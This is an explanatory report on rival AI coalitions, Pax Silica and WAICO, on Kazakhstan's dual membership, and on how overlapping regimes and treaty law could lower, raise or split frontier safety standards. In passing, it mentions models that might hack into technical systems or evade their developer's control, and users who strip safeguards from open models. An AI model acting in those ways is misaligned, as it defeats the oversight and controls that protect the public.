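# Dual membership in rival AI regimes and its effect on frontier safety standards

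## Which rival AI frameworks exist, and which states have joined more than one?

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have entered two rival AI frameworks, Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, while China proposed and hosts WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding treaty on 16 July. It was the first Central Asian state in Pax Silica, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

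The two sponsors also dominate the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most other governments will therefore buy or host AI built by one of the two, on terms that depend partly on which groups they have joined. The question is what happens to safety rules for the most capable systems when a government accepts terms from both sides.

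In international relations, a regime is a set of rules that a group of states accepts in one field, with or without an organisation to run it. Dual membership means belonging to two competing regimes that cover the same matter. Many states belong to both the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, but that is not dual membership in this sense. A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. A frontier safety standard is a rule or pledge on how developers and governments test, secure, monitor, audit or report on such models. One American example is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

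A government may promise one partner that it will require independent tests before any frontier model goes into service on its territory, while its other partner asks for no such tests. If the government doesn't enforce the promise, practice drifts towards the weaker regime (erosion). If it requires the tests of every supplier, including the second partner's, it may find the rule hard to withdraw once companies have adapted (a ratchet). If it tests only the first partner's models, the two sets of rules persist side by side (fragmentation). It is also quite possible that nothing changes, for instance because the promise was too vague to affect anyone's conduct, or because developers set their safety practices at home regardless of what the customer has signed.

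Overlapping membership is older than the present rivalry. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI that the British government prepared for its first AI Safety Summit. All 193 UN member states could attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which fell between Kazakhstan's two signatures, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues list Kazakhstan, Singapore and Togo among the countries whose leaders sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which a UN agency helped to launch in July 2026. Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica, and Togo has since signed up to WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7 summit in June as partner countries and were in Shanghai in July as founders of WAICO. Nobody treated any of this as disloyal,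 since a seat in Geneva did not compete with any other membership. Pax Silica and WAICO, the two frameworks of 2025 and 2026, compete with each other and differ a good deal in legal form.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 and coordinates it. Its founding text is a non-binding declaration. The seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Pax Silica covers the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI models, and aims to reduce dependence on adversaries for them. Safety testing of frontier models is at most a minor part of it.

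Ten partners joined the group at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total after the summit at 24, and The Next Web counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, and more than twelve other countries took part as affiliates. Kazakhstan is an attractive partner because it has large reserves of the minerals needed for advanced chips and their supply chains.

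The same summit produced the AI Opportunity Statement, formally the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Tanner and colleagues summarize it as committing them to a "pro-growth approach to AI". It includes more countries than Pax Silica but binds them less closely. Some signatories are Pax Silica members, and others have only said they want to align their AI cooperation with Washington. A state that signed both American texts does not count as a dual member here, because the two do not compete.

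On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat" convened by Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience, which are the closest Pax Silica has to its own institutions. One aim, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, is to fight the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI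 Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese official newspaper, dismissed the signatories as an "exclusive small circle".

Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany, the Netherlands or any other partner that joined in June. Joining WAICO is therefore probably not the reason. It seems more likely that Pax Silica now has an inner group of early members, which would have excluded Kazakhstan whatever it had done in Shanghai.

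The coalition's funding is still uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### WAICO

WAICO is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists Zhaslan Madiyev, Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development,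 as Kazakhstan's signatory.

The most detailed legal reading of the WAICO agreement so far comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, building AI capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards". The last is the one that could affect frontier safety, because an organisation with power over common standards can raise or lower them. Magliveras thinks WAICO might in time issue binding principles without a further treaty, though it has not begun to do so.

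The two organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of all members for a quorum. It works by consensus and, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Fewer than half the members can therefore carry a motion. With 29 members, a quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough if only a quorum attends and everyone present votes (Magliveras gives 13, but the fractions round up). With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18.

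On paper, WAICO, the Chinese framework, is easier to join than Pax Silica but takes longer to leave. Any state may join with the Council's approval, and the agreement sets no criteria for applicants. Nothing in Magliveras's account of the membership rules stops a member from belonging to a rival group, so a state that joins Pax Silica does not lose its place in WAICO. The Council can also grant observer status to non-members, which would let a cautious government attend without joining. A member must give at least a year's written notice to leave, and it still owes any unpaid contributions. The Council sets contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services.

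Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. A ninth followed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the first 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They are mostly Asian, African and Latin American, with Belarus, Serbia and Georgia from Europe. By a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats, they cover nearly half of the world's land and people, though most have little AI capability of their own.

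All 38 have signed, but the treaty needs three ratifications before it enters into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first to do so and invited more countries to join, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). On 18 November, Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's Prime Minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement, which in treaty practice has the same effect as ratification. By early December there was no report of a third ratification, from Kazakhstan or any other country, and so no sign that the treaty was in force.

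Magliveras emphasizes a side effect of the low threshold. If WAICO starts work with three members, two of them make a quorum, so China and Russia could hold a valid Council session alone and settle the early rules before most signatories had a vote. Magliveras adds that a single vote in favour might then be enough. This would require the other member to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of two thirds, but a very small founding Council is a concern either way.

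### Who is on both lists

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | United States | United States | China |
| Start | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement | Treaty, not known to be in force |
| Organs | State Department coordinates; ten members have proposed working groups | None | Council and Secretariat |
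| Signatories | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Named as also in the rival camp | Kazakhstan | None beyond Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

The Pax Silica founders, the June joiners and the three other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration total twenty. Kazakhstan is the only one of them among the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list. Reuters in August and RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* also called it the only country in both initiatives. This does not seem to have changed in the autumn. China was still giving WAICO's membership as 38 in November, and there has been no report of a second dual member or of Kazakhstan withdrawing from either group.

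A second case of dual membership might be found among the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The statement has more signatories than Pax Silica and requires less of them, so a government could easily have signed it in Washington and then joined a rival framework in Shanghai.

Kazakhstan is therefore the only one of more than sixty participants to have joined rival frameworks, and Washington values it more for its minerals than for any AI it builds. One state's conduct over five months cannot support a general claim about how dual membership affects safety standards, so most of the evidence has to come from fields where states have belonged to rival regimes for longer.

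### The draft letter

The State Department has considered forbidding dual membership. Reuters saw an internal draft letter to that effect, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report on 16 August 2026 as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The letter was intended for the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters counts 35 signatories, including the United States, so presumably 34 governments would receive it.

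In the draft, the department's officials told partners to "choose deliberately". They argued that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment rather than a subscription, and that a state cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Newspapers quoted a blunter line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China or WAICO, but a US official confirmed to Reuters that countries signing up to Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American one.

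This would be an exclusivity rule, which bars members of one regime from joining its rival, and Washington would be adding it after Kazakhstan had already joined both. It would serve as a warning to the other recipients. Reuters interprets the move as an attempt to deny China resources in the race to build the most capable AI. China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such moves would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", and the Kazakh embassy did not respond.

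The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change first. The Next Web found that it was still unsent later in August, and nothing published by early December suggests that it has been sent since. Kazakhstan remains in both groups.

A Kazakh diplomat could also dispute the letter if it were sent as drafted. The officials objected to initiatives that duplicate Pax Silica and whose expectations conflict with American ones, and the diplomat could deny both charges. Pax Silica is about supply chains, while WAICO is mostly about capacity building and access. Kazakhstan's obligations under both are limited for now, since it has signed one non-binding text and another that, as far as has been reported, needs one more ratification to take effect.

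## Do the frameworks' promises on frontier safety conflict?

Kazakhstan's two memberships do not impose contradictory duties on frontier safety, because neither requires it to do much in that area. The two camps clash over suppliers and loyalty instead. The rules on testing, security, incident reporting and audits are mostly in European, American and Chinese law and in company pledges, and they apply whether or not a customer's government has joined Pax Silica or WAICO.

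### What the founding texts require

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has fewer than 500 words and mentions frontier models once, in a list of technologies on which members hope to work together. The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security, but they do not define trustworthiness or provide a way to check it. They do not promise to test models, report incidents or commission audits.

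The members come a little closer on security, where they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". That could cover theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that amount to a working copy of the model, but only for members that have such a policy.

The main benefit is access to American and allied technology, which members will "endeavor to provide" to trusted partners. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that this offer did not yet come with licensing requirements. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as a "political and material perimeter", which fits the framework's text much better than any reading centred on safety.

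The AI Opportunity Statement is looser still. Its three shared priorities are pro-innovation regulation, cooperation on supply chains and research, and the mobilisation of private industry. It mentions testing once, where the signatories hope for rules that let builders and startups "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Companies should therefore be free to test, but no government commits to requiring it. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policy over strict regulation. That goes somewhat beyond the wording, which does not mention strict regulation. A government could argue that mandatory tests build trust and so attract investment, though American officials would probably disagree.

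According to Magliveras, the last of the four purposes in Article 2 of WAICO's agreement is to address the risks of AI together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". But the functions in Article 3 give members little to do about safety beyond aligning their rules, sharing good practice and bringing global governance closer to the UN's process. None of the members' duties that Magliveras describes concerns testing a model, reporting an incident or admitting an auditor. Safety is also not among the three work priorities that SESEC lists.

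WAICO could still develop safety rules later through its work on technical standards. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape those standards together or in practice adopt Chinese ones. Magliveras expects any rules WAICO produces to also influence discussions at the UN, where no one is negotiating a treaty on AI.

The United States is unlikely to give Pax Silica a similar role. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg of the State Department said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordination on cybersecurity and threats to infrastructure, so any safety rule Pax Silica adopts would most likely be a duty to share information about attacks.

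Even on incidents, the sponsors are not wholly opposed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026. Trump played the agreement down within days, arguing that America was leading. Still, a dual member that warned both governments about a dangerous incident would be doing what they had agreed to do with each other.

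Both camps also encourage open models, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Opportunity Statement endorses open as well as closed models, and WAICO's agreement calls for joint work on an open-source ecosystem. Neither sets safety conditions for open models. This may matter more for frontier safety than any difference between the texts, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model and its developer cannot recall it.

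### Where governments and companies have set the rules

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these developers a way to show that they comply. A signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model against those limits and in most cases brings in independent evaluators. It reports serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

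Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both, as it does to any developer that puts a model on the European market. A Chinese company selling in Germany therefore has the same obligations as OpenAI. These obligations did not stop the EU from joining Pax Silica, which the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented in terms of supply-chain security and economic opportunity.

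In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter normal reporting deadline of 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 will require one every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require outside audits.

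The federal scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that the order itself bars its use to create a licensing or permit requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that the 30-day limit on the government's access to a model was shorter than some in the industry had expected. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the order in May because he disliked what he saw and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A classified process at the National Security Agency sets the threshold for the "covered frontier models" to which the order applies, so Freshfields, a law firm, warned developers that they would have little visibility into what the threshold is.

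The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that practice has moved the other way. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House has also refused to publish the framework it uses to test models, and the center calls the result licensing in all but name. That label is a matter of opinion, but the secrecy means that a foreign government buying an American model cannot find out which federal tests the model passed or copy those tests.

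The export controls also suggest that the rivalry concerns safety as well as supply. If Washington treats a frontier model as a sensitive export, a customer's access may depend on both how well it protects technology and whose partner it is.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is another voluntary agreement. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into technical systems. The accord's fourth and final step is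 presumably the internal monitoring team that later appeared among the companies' deadlines.

The text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn these steps into law. Until then nothing enforces them, and Trump called them "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did some of this in some form or had promised to. The first deadlines came only in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to hold a first meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January. They have set no date by which an auditor must finish its work.

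Congress could replace all this with a federal law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Duball described Congress as at an impasse in September.

The most ambitious new text outside the United States is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. It contains the provisions that Pax Silica and WAICO lack. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to independent third-party evaluation and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open models.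 The signatories promise less on incidents, where they "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The signatory governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and Kazakhstan did not sign. Developers have also made ten voluntary pledges in the British-brokered Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December).

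The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has the only treaty devoted to the risks of AI. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* requires parties to assess and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by testing systems before first use where appropriate. The convention is broad, does not require parties to apply it to national security, and was not written with frontier models in mind. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and Magliveras counted none in August 2026.

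China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. American federal law requires no such check before launch, but the Chinese check is mainly for banned speech. It would not necessarily catch a model that could evade its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. A separate government-backed framework, updated in 2025, covers these dangers but is not binding.

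China set out its international position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which it resubmitted to a UN panel in November 2025 (China 2025). The initiative calls on states to give equal weight to development and security and to build a system for testing AI by level of risk. WAICO grew partly out of the initiative, so if WAICO writes a testing standard, its drafters will probably start there.

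| Rule | Issuer | Whom it binds | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the code's safety chapter | European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Assess and reduce risk, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
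| RAISE Act and SB 315, both from January 2027 | New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Publish frameworks, report incidents; in Illinois, annual audits from 2028 | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Executive Order 14409 | US president | Developers that opt in | Up to 30 days' government access before release | None |
| Joint Commitment | White House and six companies | The six companies, "morally" | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None |
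| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | The signatories, politically | Common evaluation framework, independent evaluation | None |
| AI convention, not in force | Council of Europe | States that ratify | Manage risks to rights and democracy | None |
| Interim Measures | China | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Orders to correct, suspension of service |

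Every rule in the table that carries a penalty applies to companies. Kazakhstan's president has endorsed the Joint Commitment as the "Washington Model", but that did not make his government a party to it. Kazakhstan could copy any of these rules into its own law without breaching anything it signed in Washington or Shanghai.

### Three kinds of conflict

The word "conflict" covers three situations that have different remedies, and much of the argument over dual membership comes from running them together.

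Nothing in the present frameworks imposes contradictory duties on a dual member. That would happen if, for example, one regime obliged a state to keep untested models out and another obliged it to let them in. A company might come closer to such a conflict. If a developer learned something about its model in the classified American process, and European rules required it to report the same thing to the AI Office, it might have to choose between keeping the information secret and reporting it. No such case is publicly known.

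More often, one rule permits what another forbids or requires. A company can then always comply with both by following the stricter rule, and the only question is who will bear the cost. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them in an attack that injures people, which all three regimes treat as a reportable incident. California allows 15 days for the report unless more lives are in imminent danger, the EU code allows five days for a serious breach, and New York will allow 72 hours. A company that reports to all three within 72 hours meets each of these deadlines.

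If WAICO one day recommends light checks and another partner insists on independent testing, a state that belongs to both regimes can stay in good standing with both by testing everything. It could also be tempted to test nothing and cite WAICO's recommendation as justification.

Differences over frontier safety are now sharper within the American camp than between Washington and Beijing. The EU has mandatory rules with fines, while the US federal government asks for voluntary participation. Tanner and colleagues report that at one of last summer's AI meetings, the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom, while the White House's adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Yet the EU is in Pax Silica. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November and Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration six days later. Washington evidently accepted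 their signatures, so it does not seem to treat strict safety pledges as disloyal.

Finally, one regime may object to membership in the other, whatever the other's rules contain. The State Department's draft letter is an example. According to El-Taher (2026), countries that depend on American technology could face export controls on advanced chips and limits on dealing with Chinese companies, while China offers open-source models, training and help with infrastructure. Obeying the stricter safety rule would not help a government in this position, because no safety rule is in dispute. Kazakhstan, for example, could still receive the letter after adopting the EU's code in full.

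### How treaty law handles two treaties that clash

If WAICO or a future American-led body adopted binding safety rules, states could face contradictory duties. International law has rules for such conflicts, most of them in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China, Russia and Kazakhstan are parties to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

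In a hypothetical case, a Testing Treaty requires members to keep a frontier model out of service until an independent evaluator has tested it. A Recognition Treaty requires members to admit any model that another member's government has certified, without further tests. State A has joined both treaties, State B only the Testing Treaty, and State C only the Recognition Treaty. A company in C builds a model, C's government certifies it based on the company's own paperwork, and the company applies to sell it in A.

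Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. If state A has one treaty with B and another with C, both therefore bind A, and it cannot use its promise to C as an excuse for breaking its promise to B.

Neither treaty has cancelled the other. Under Article 59, a later treaty on the same subject ends an earlier one if the states meant to replace it or made the two impossible to apply together, but only if all the parties to the earlier treaty concluded the later one. Whichever treaty came first, either B or C is a party to it but not to the later one.

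Article 30 then determines which treaty applies between each pair of states. If A, B and C had all joined both treaties, the later one would prevail wherever the two were incompatible. But A and B share only the Testing Treaty, so it applies between them, and A and C share only the Recognition Treaty, so it applies between them. A is therefore obliged to B to refuse a model and obliged to C to admit the same model, whichever treaty it signed first.

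A has to break one promise, and the convention leaves A to choose which. Lawyers call this the principle of political decision. If A admits the model, B can demand that A stop, claim reparation for any damage and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend its own performance of the Testing Treaty. If A refuses, C has the same remedies under the Recognition Treaty. A government in this position will tend to compare what B and C can do to it, and may give little weight to the model's safety.

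If a fourth state, D, joins both treaties, the later treaty prevails between A and D. If that is the Recognition Treaty, A can admit D's untested model without breaching its obligations to D. But B joined the Testing Treaty because a dangerous model running in A could harm people in B, and A's arrangement with D does not reduce that danger.

The UN's International Law Commission discussed this difficulty in its 2006 report on the fragmentation of international law, finalised by Martti Koskenniemi. Article 30 works tolerably for treaties made up of two-way exchanges, such as tariff cuts, but badly for treaties whose duties each member owes to the whole group, such as those on disarmament or human rights. A duty to test frontier models would be closer to disarmament than to tariffs, so applying it between some pairs of members and not others would defeat much of its purpose.

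The 2006 report also takes a broad view of conflict, under which two rules conflict if they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem, even if a state can obey both. It treats two treaties as covering the same subject if carrying out one affects how the other is carried out. On that test, a supply-chain treaty could conflict with a safety treaty even if their titles had nothing in common, and a state could not escape Article 30 by calling one of them a trade agreement.

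The Commission also advised lawyers to look for a compatible reading before declaring a conflict. If the Recognition Treaty allowed "necessary" safety measures, for example, A could test C's model and keep both promises. Better still, the drafters can settle the matter in advance, because Article 30 gives effect to a clause that makes one treaty yield to another. If the Recognition Treaty contained such a clause in favour of the Testing Treaty, C would have accepted it on joining, and A could insist on tests without breaching either treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a clause of this kind, which lets parties keep applying their existing agreements on the same matters, but only in ways consistent with the convention's object and purpose.

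Article 18 applies before a treaty takes effect, as is now the case with WAICO's agreement. A state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This obligation is easy to meet. Kazakhstan would hardly defeat the purpose of an organisation for AI cooperation by also joining a coalition on minerals and chips. Georgia is in a similar position, having signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in July 2026, and neither treaty requires it to choose between them.

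Article 18 also makes it easy to leave before ratifying. A signatory need only announce that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. If Washington sent its letter while Kazakhstan had signed but not ratified, Kazakhstan could be out of WAICO within days. Once Kazakhstan had ratified and the agreement was in force, leaving would take at least a year, because members must give one year's notice.

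### Why a declaration falls outside these rules

The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states if international law governs those agreements. Whether a text qualifies depends on what the parties intended, as its wording and circumstances show, and its title does not settle the question. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement.

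Pax Silica's declaration falls well short of that line. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and they have no procedure for ratifying the text or withdrawing from it. The AI Opportunity Statement is worded similarly. The Paris Declaration uses firmer verbs, but the Dutch government publishes it as a diplomatic statement, and companies signed it alongside governments. The Joint Commitment is not an agreement between states.

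If the Testing Treaty were only a declaration, A would owe C a legal duty to admit the model, and B would have no legal claim. Articles 18, 26, 30 and 59 would not cover B's position. Similarly, once WAICO's agreement is in force and Kazakhstan has ratified it, Kazakhstan's only legal obligations under the two real frameworks will be to WAICO, the Chinese-sponsored one. If their requirements ever conflicted, a treaty lawyer would have to advise Kazakhstan to honour WAICO's.

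Legal priority may matter little compared with Washington's control over exports of advanced chips and frontier models. The United States can restrict both under its own law without showing that Kazakhstan has broken any promise. By contrast, China would have a legal claim if a WAICO member ignored a binding decision, but Magliveras's account of the agreement describes no penalty for doing so.

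## How could membership in two regimes lower, raise or split a standard?

Where treaty law does not decide which commitment comes first, a dual member will mostly follow its interests. Political scientists study such situations as regime complexes, which Raustiala and Victor define in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) as sets of partly overlapping institutions that govern one field with no agreed ranking. Their example is the ownership of plant genes. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, required members to protect new plant varieties. The Convention on Biological Diversity gave states control over wild plants and a claim to share in the profits. The two had broadly the same members.

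Governments took different positions in the two bodies, sometimes unintentionally. Environment ministries used the biodiversity talks to demand that wealth from plants be redistributed, while trade ministries from the same governments had barely begun to review the patent rules that prompted the demand. A member of two AI regimes may therefore act inconsistently simply because a different ministry handles each membership.

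Some of the inconsistency is deliberate. Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), describe forum shopping, in which a state picks the body most likely to decide in its favour. Regime shifting is more ambitious, since the state moves an issue to another body to change the rules themselves. Helfer (2004), in *Regime Shifting*, describes how developing countries unhappy with TRIPS took intellectual property questions to bodies whose mandates suited them better. States can also write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another in order to weaken it, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

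Alter and Meunier expect little of this to matter where governments agree on a problem and its remedy, because those governments will write matching rules or quickly remove contradictions. Dual membership should change a safety standard only if the two camps, or the dual member and one of its partners, want different things.

### How a standard falls

Dual membership could change a standard most directly through bargaining with an outside option, meaning what a state can still get elsewhere if it leaves. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, start with a group of states that dislikes an institution's rules and cannot change them from within. If the group has no alternative, the rules stay. If it has one and the other members believe it would use it, the institution should normally adapt to avoid losing authority. If the others doubt the threat, or someone with a veto blocks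 the change, the group is likely to turn to a rival body or build one.

A standard can therefore fall before anyone joins a second regime, and counting memberships alone will not reveal the decline. Morse and Keohane add that state power largely determines who has a credible outside option. A small state's threat to leave matters only if the other members value its participation.

The same leverage could raise a standard if the dissatisfied states wanted stricter rules. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* makes the related, more hopeful argument that setting up a rival to a deadlocked institution is costly and so shows that the dissatisfied states are serious. The two sides may then reach an accommodation and cooperate more than before. The article's case studies make this plausible but can't show how often it happens.

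A dual member can also follow whichever regime's rule is easier, while the stricter one stays formally intact. According to Alter and Meunier, governments with different preferences block attempts to clarify overlapping rules, because the ambiguity lets them choose. They draw on Judith Kelley's research on election monitoring, which found that governments encouraged friendly observers, made work very hard for unfriendly ones and used the conflicting reports to justify suspect elections.

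Dual membership can also make the rule itself vaguer. Negotiators who know that members hold conflicting commitments tend to choose wording that everyone can claim to satisfy. TRIPS, for instance, lets states protect plant varieties through patents or through an "effective sui generis system", a purpose-built scheme that the agreement does not specify. The negotiators planned a review after four years, but it dragged on. Raustiala and Victor found that large negotiations with public deadlines tended to produce such compromises, while narrower bodies could wait until their members agreed. AI summits also work to public deadlines, which may be one reason their declarations are broad.

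Vague rules are also easy to obey. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance often reflects treaties that require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A regime whose rules became vaguer could therefore lose most of its effect on what states do while its compliance record improved.

Scholars dispute who gains from overlapping regimes. Drezner (2009), in *The power and peril of international regime complexity*, argues that complexity may favour powerful states. Alter and Meunier explain his point: rich governments can best afford the experts and lawyers needed to work across many institutions. The TRIPS dispute partly supports Drezner. Developing countries won more flexibility than American and European patent holders wanted, and used it to resist some American pressure for stricter bilateral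 deals, but they did not fundamentally loosen the agreement.

### When competition raises a standard

Competition does not have to lower standards. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay, Drezner suggested that rival organisations might perform better because each would fear losing its great-power members. *Race to the Bottom* (Pratt, 2018) models when to expect improvement and when to expect decline.

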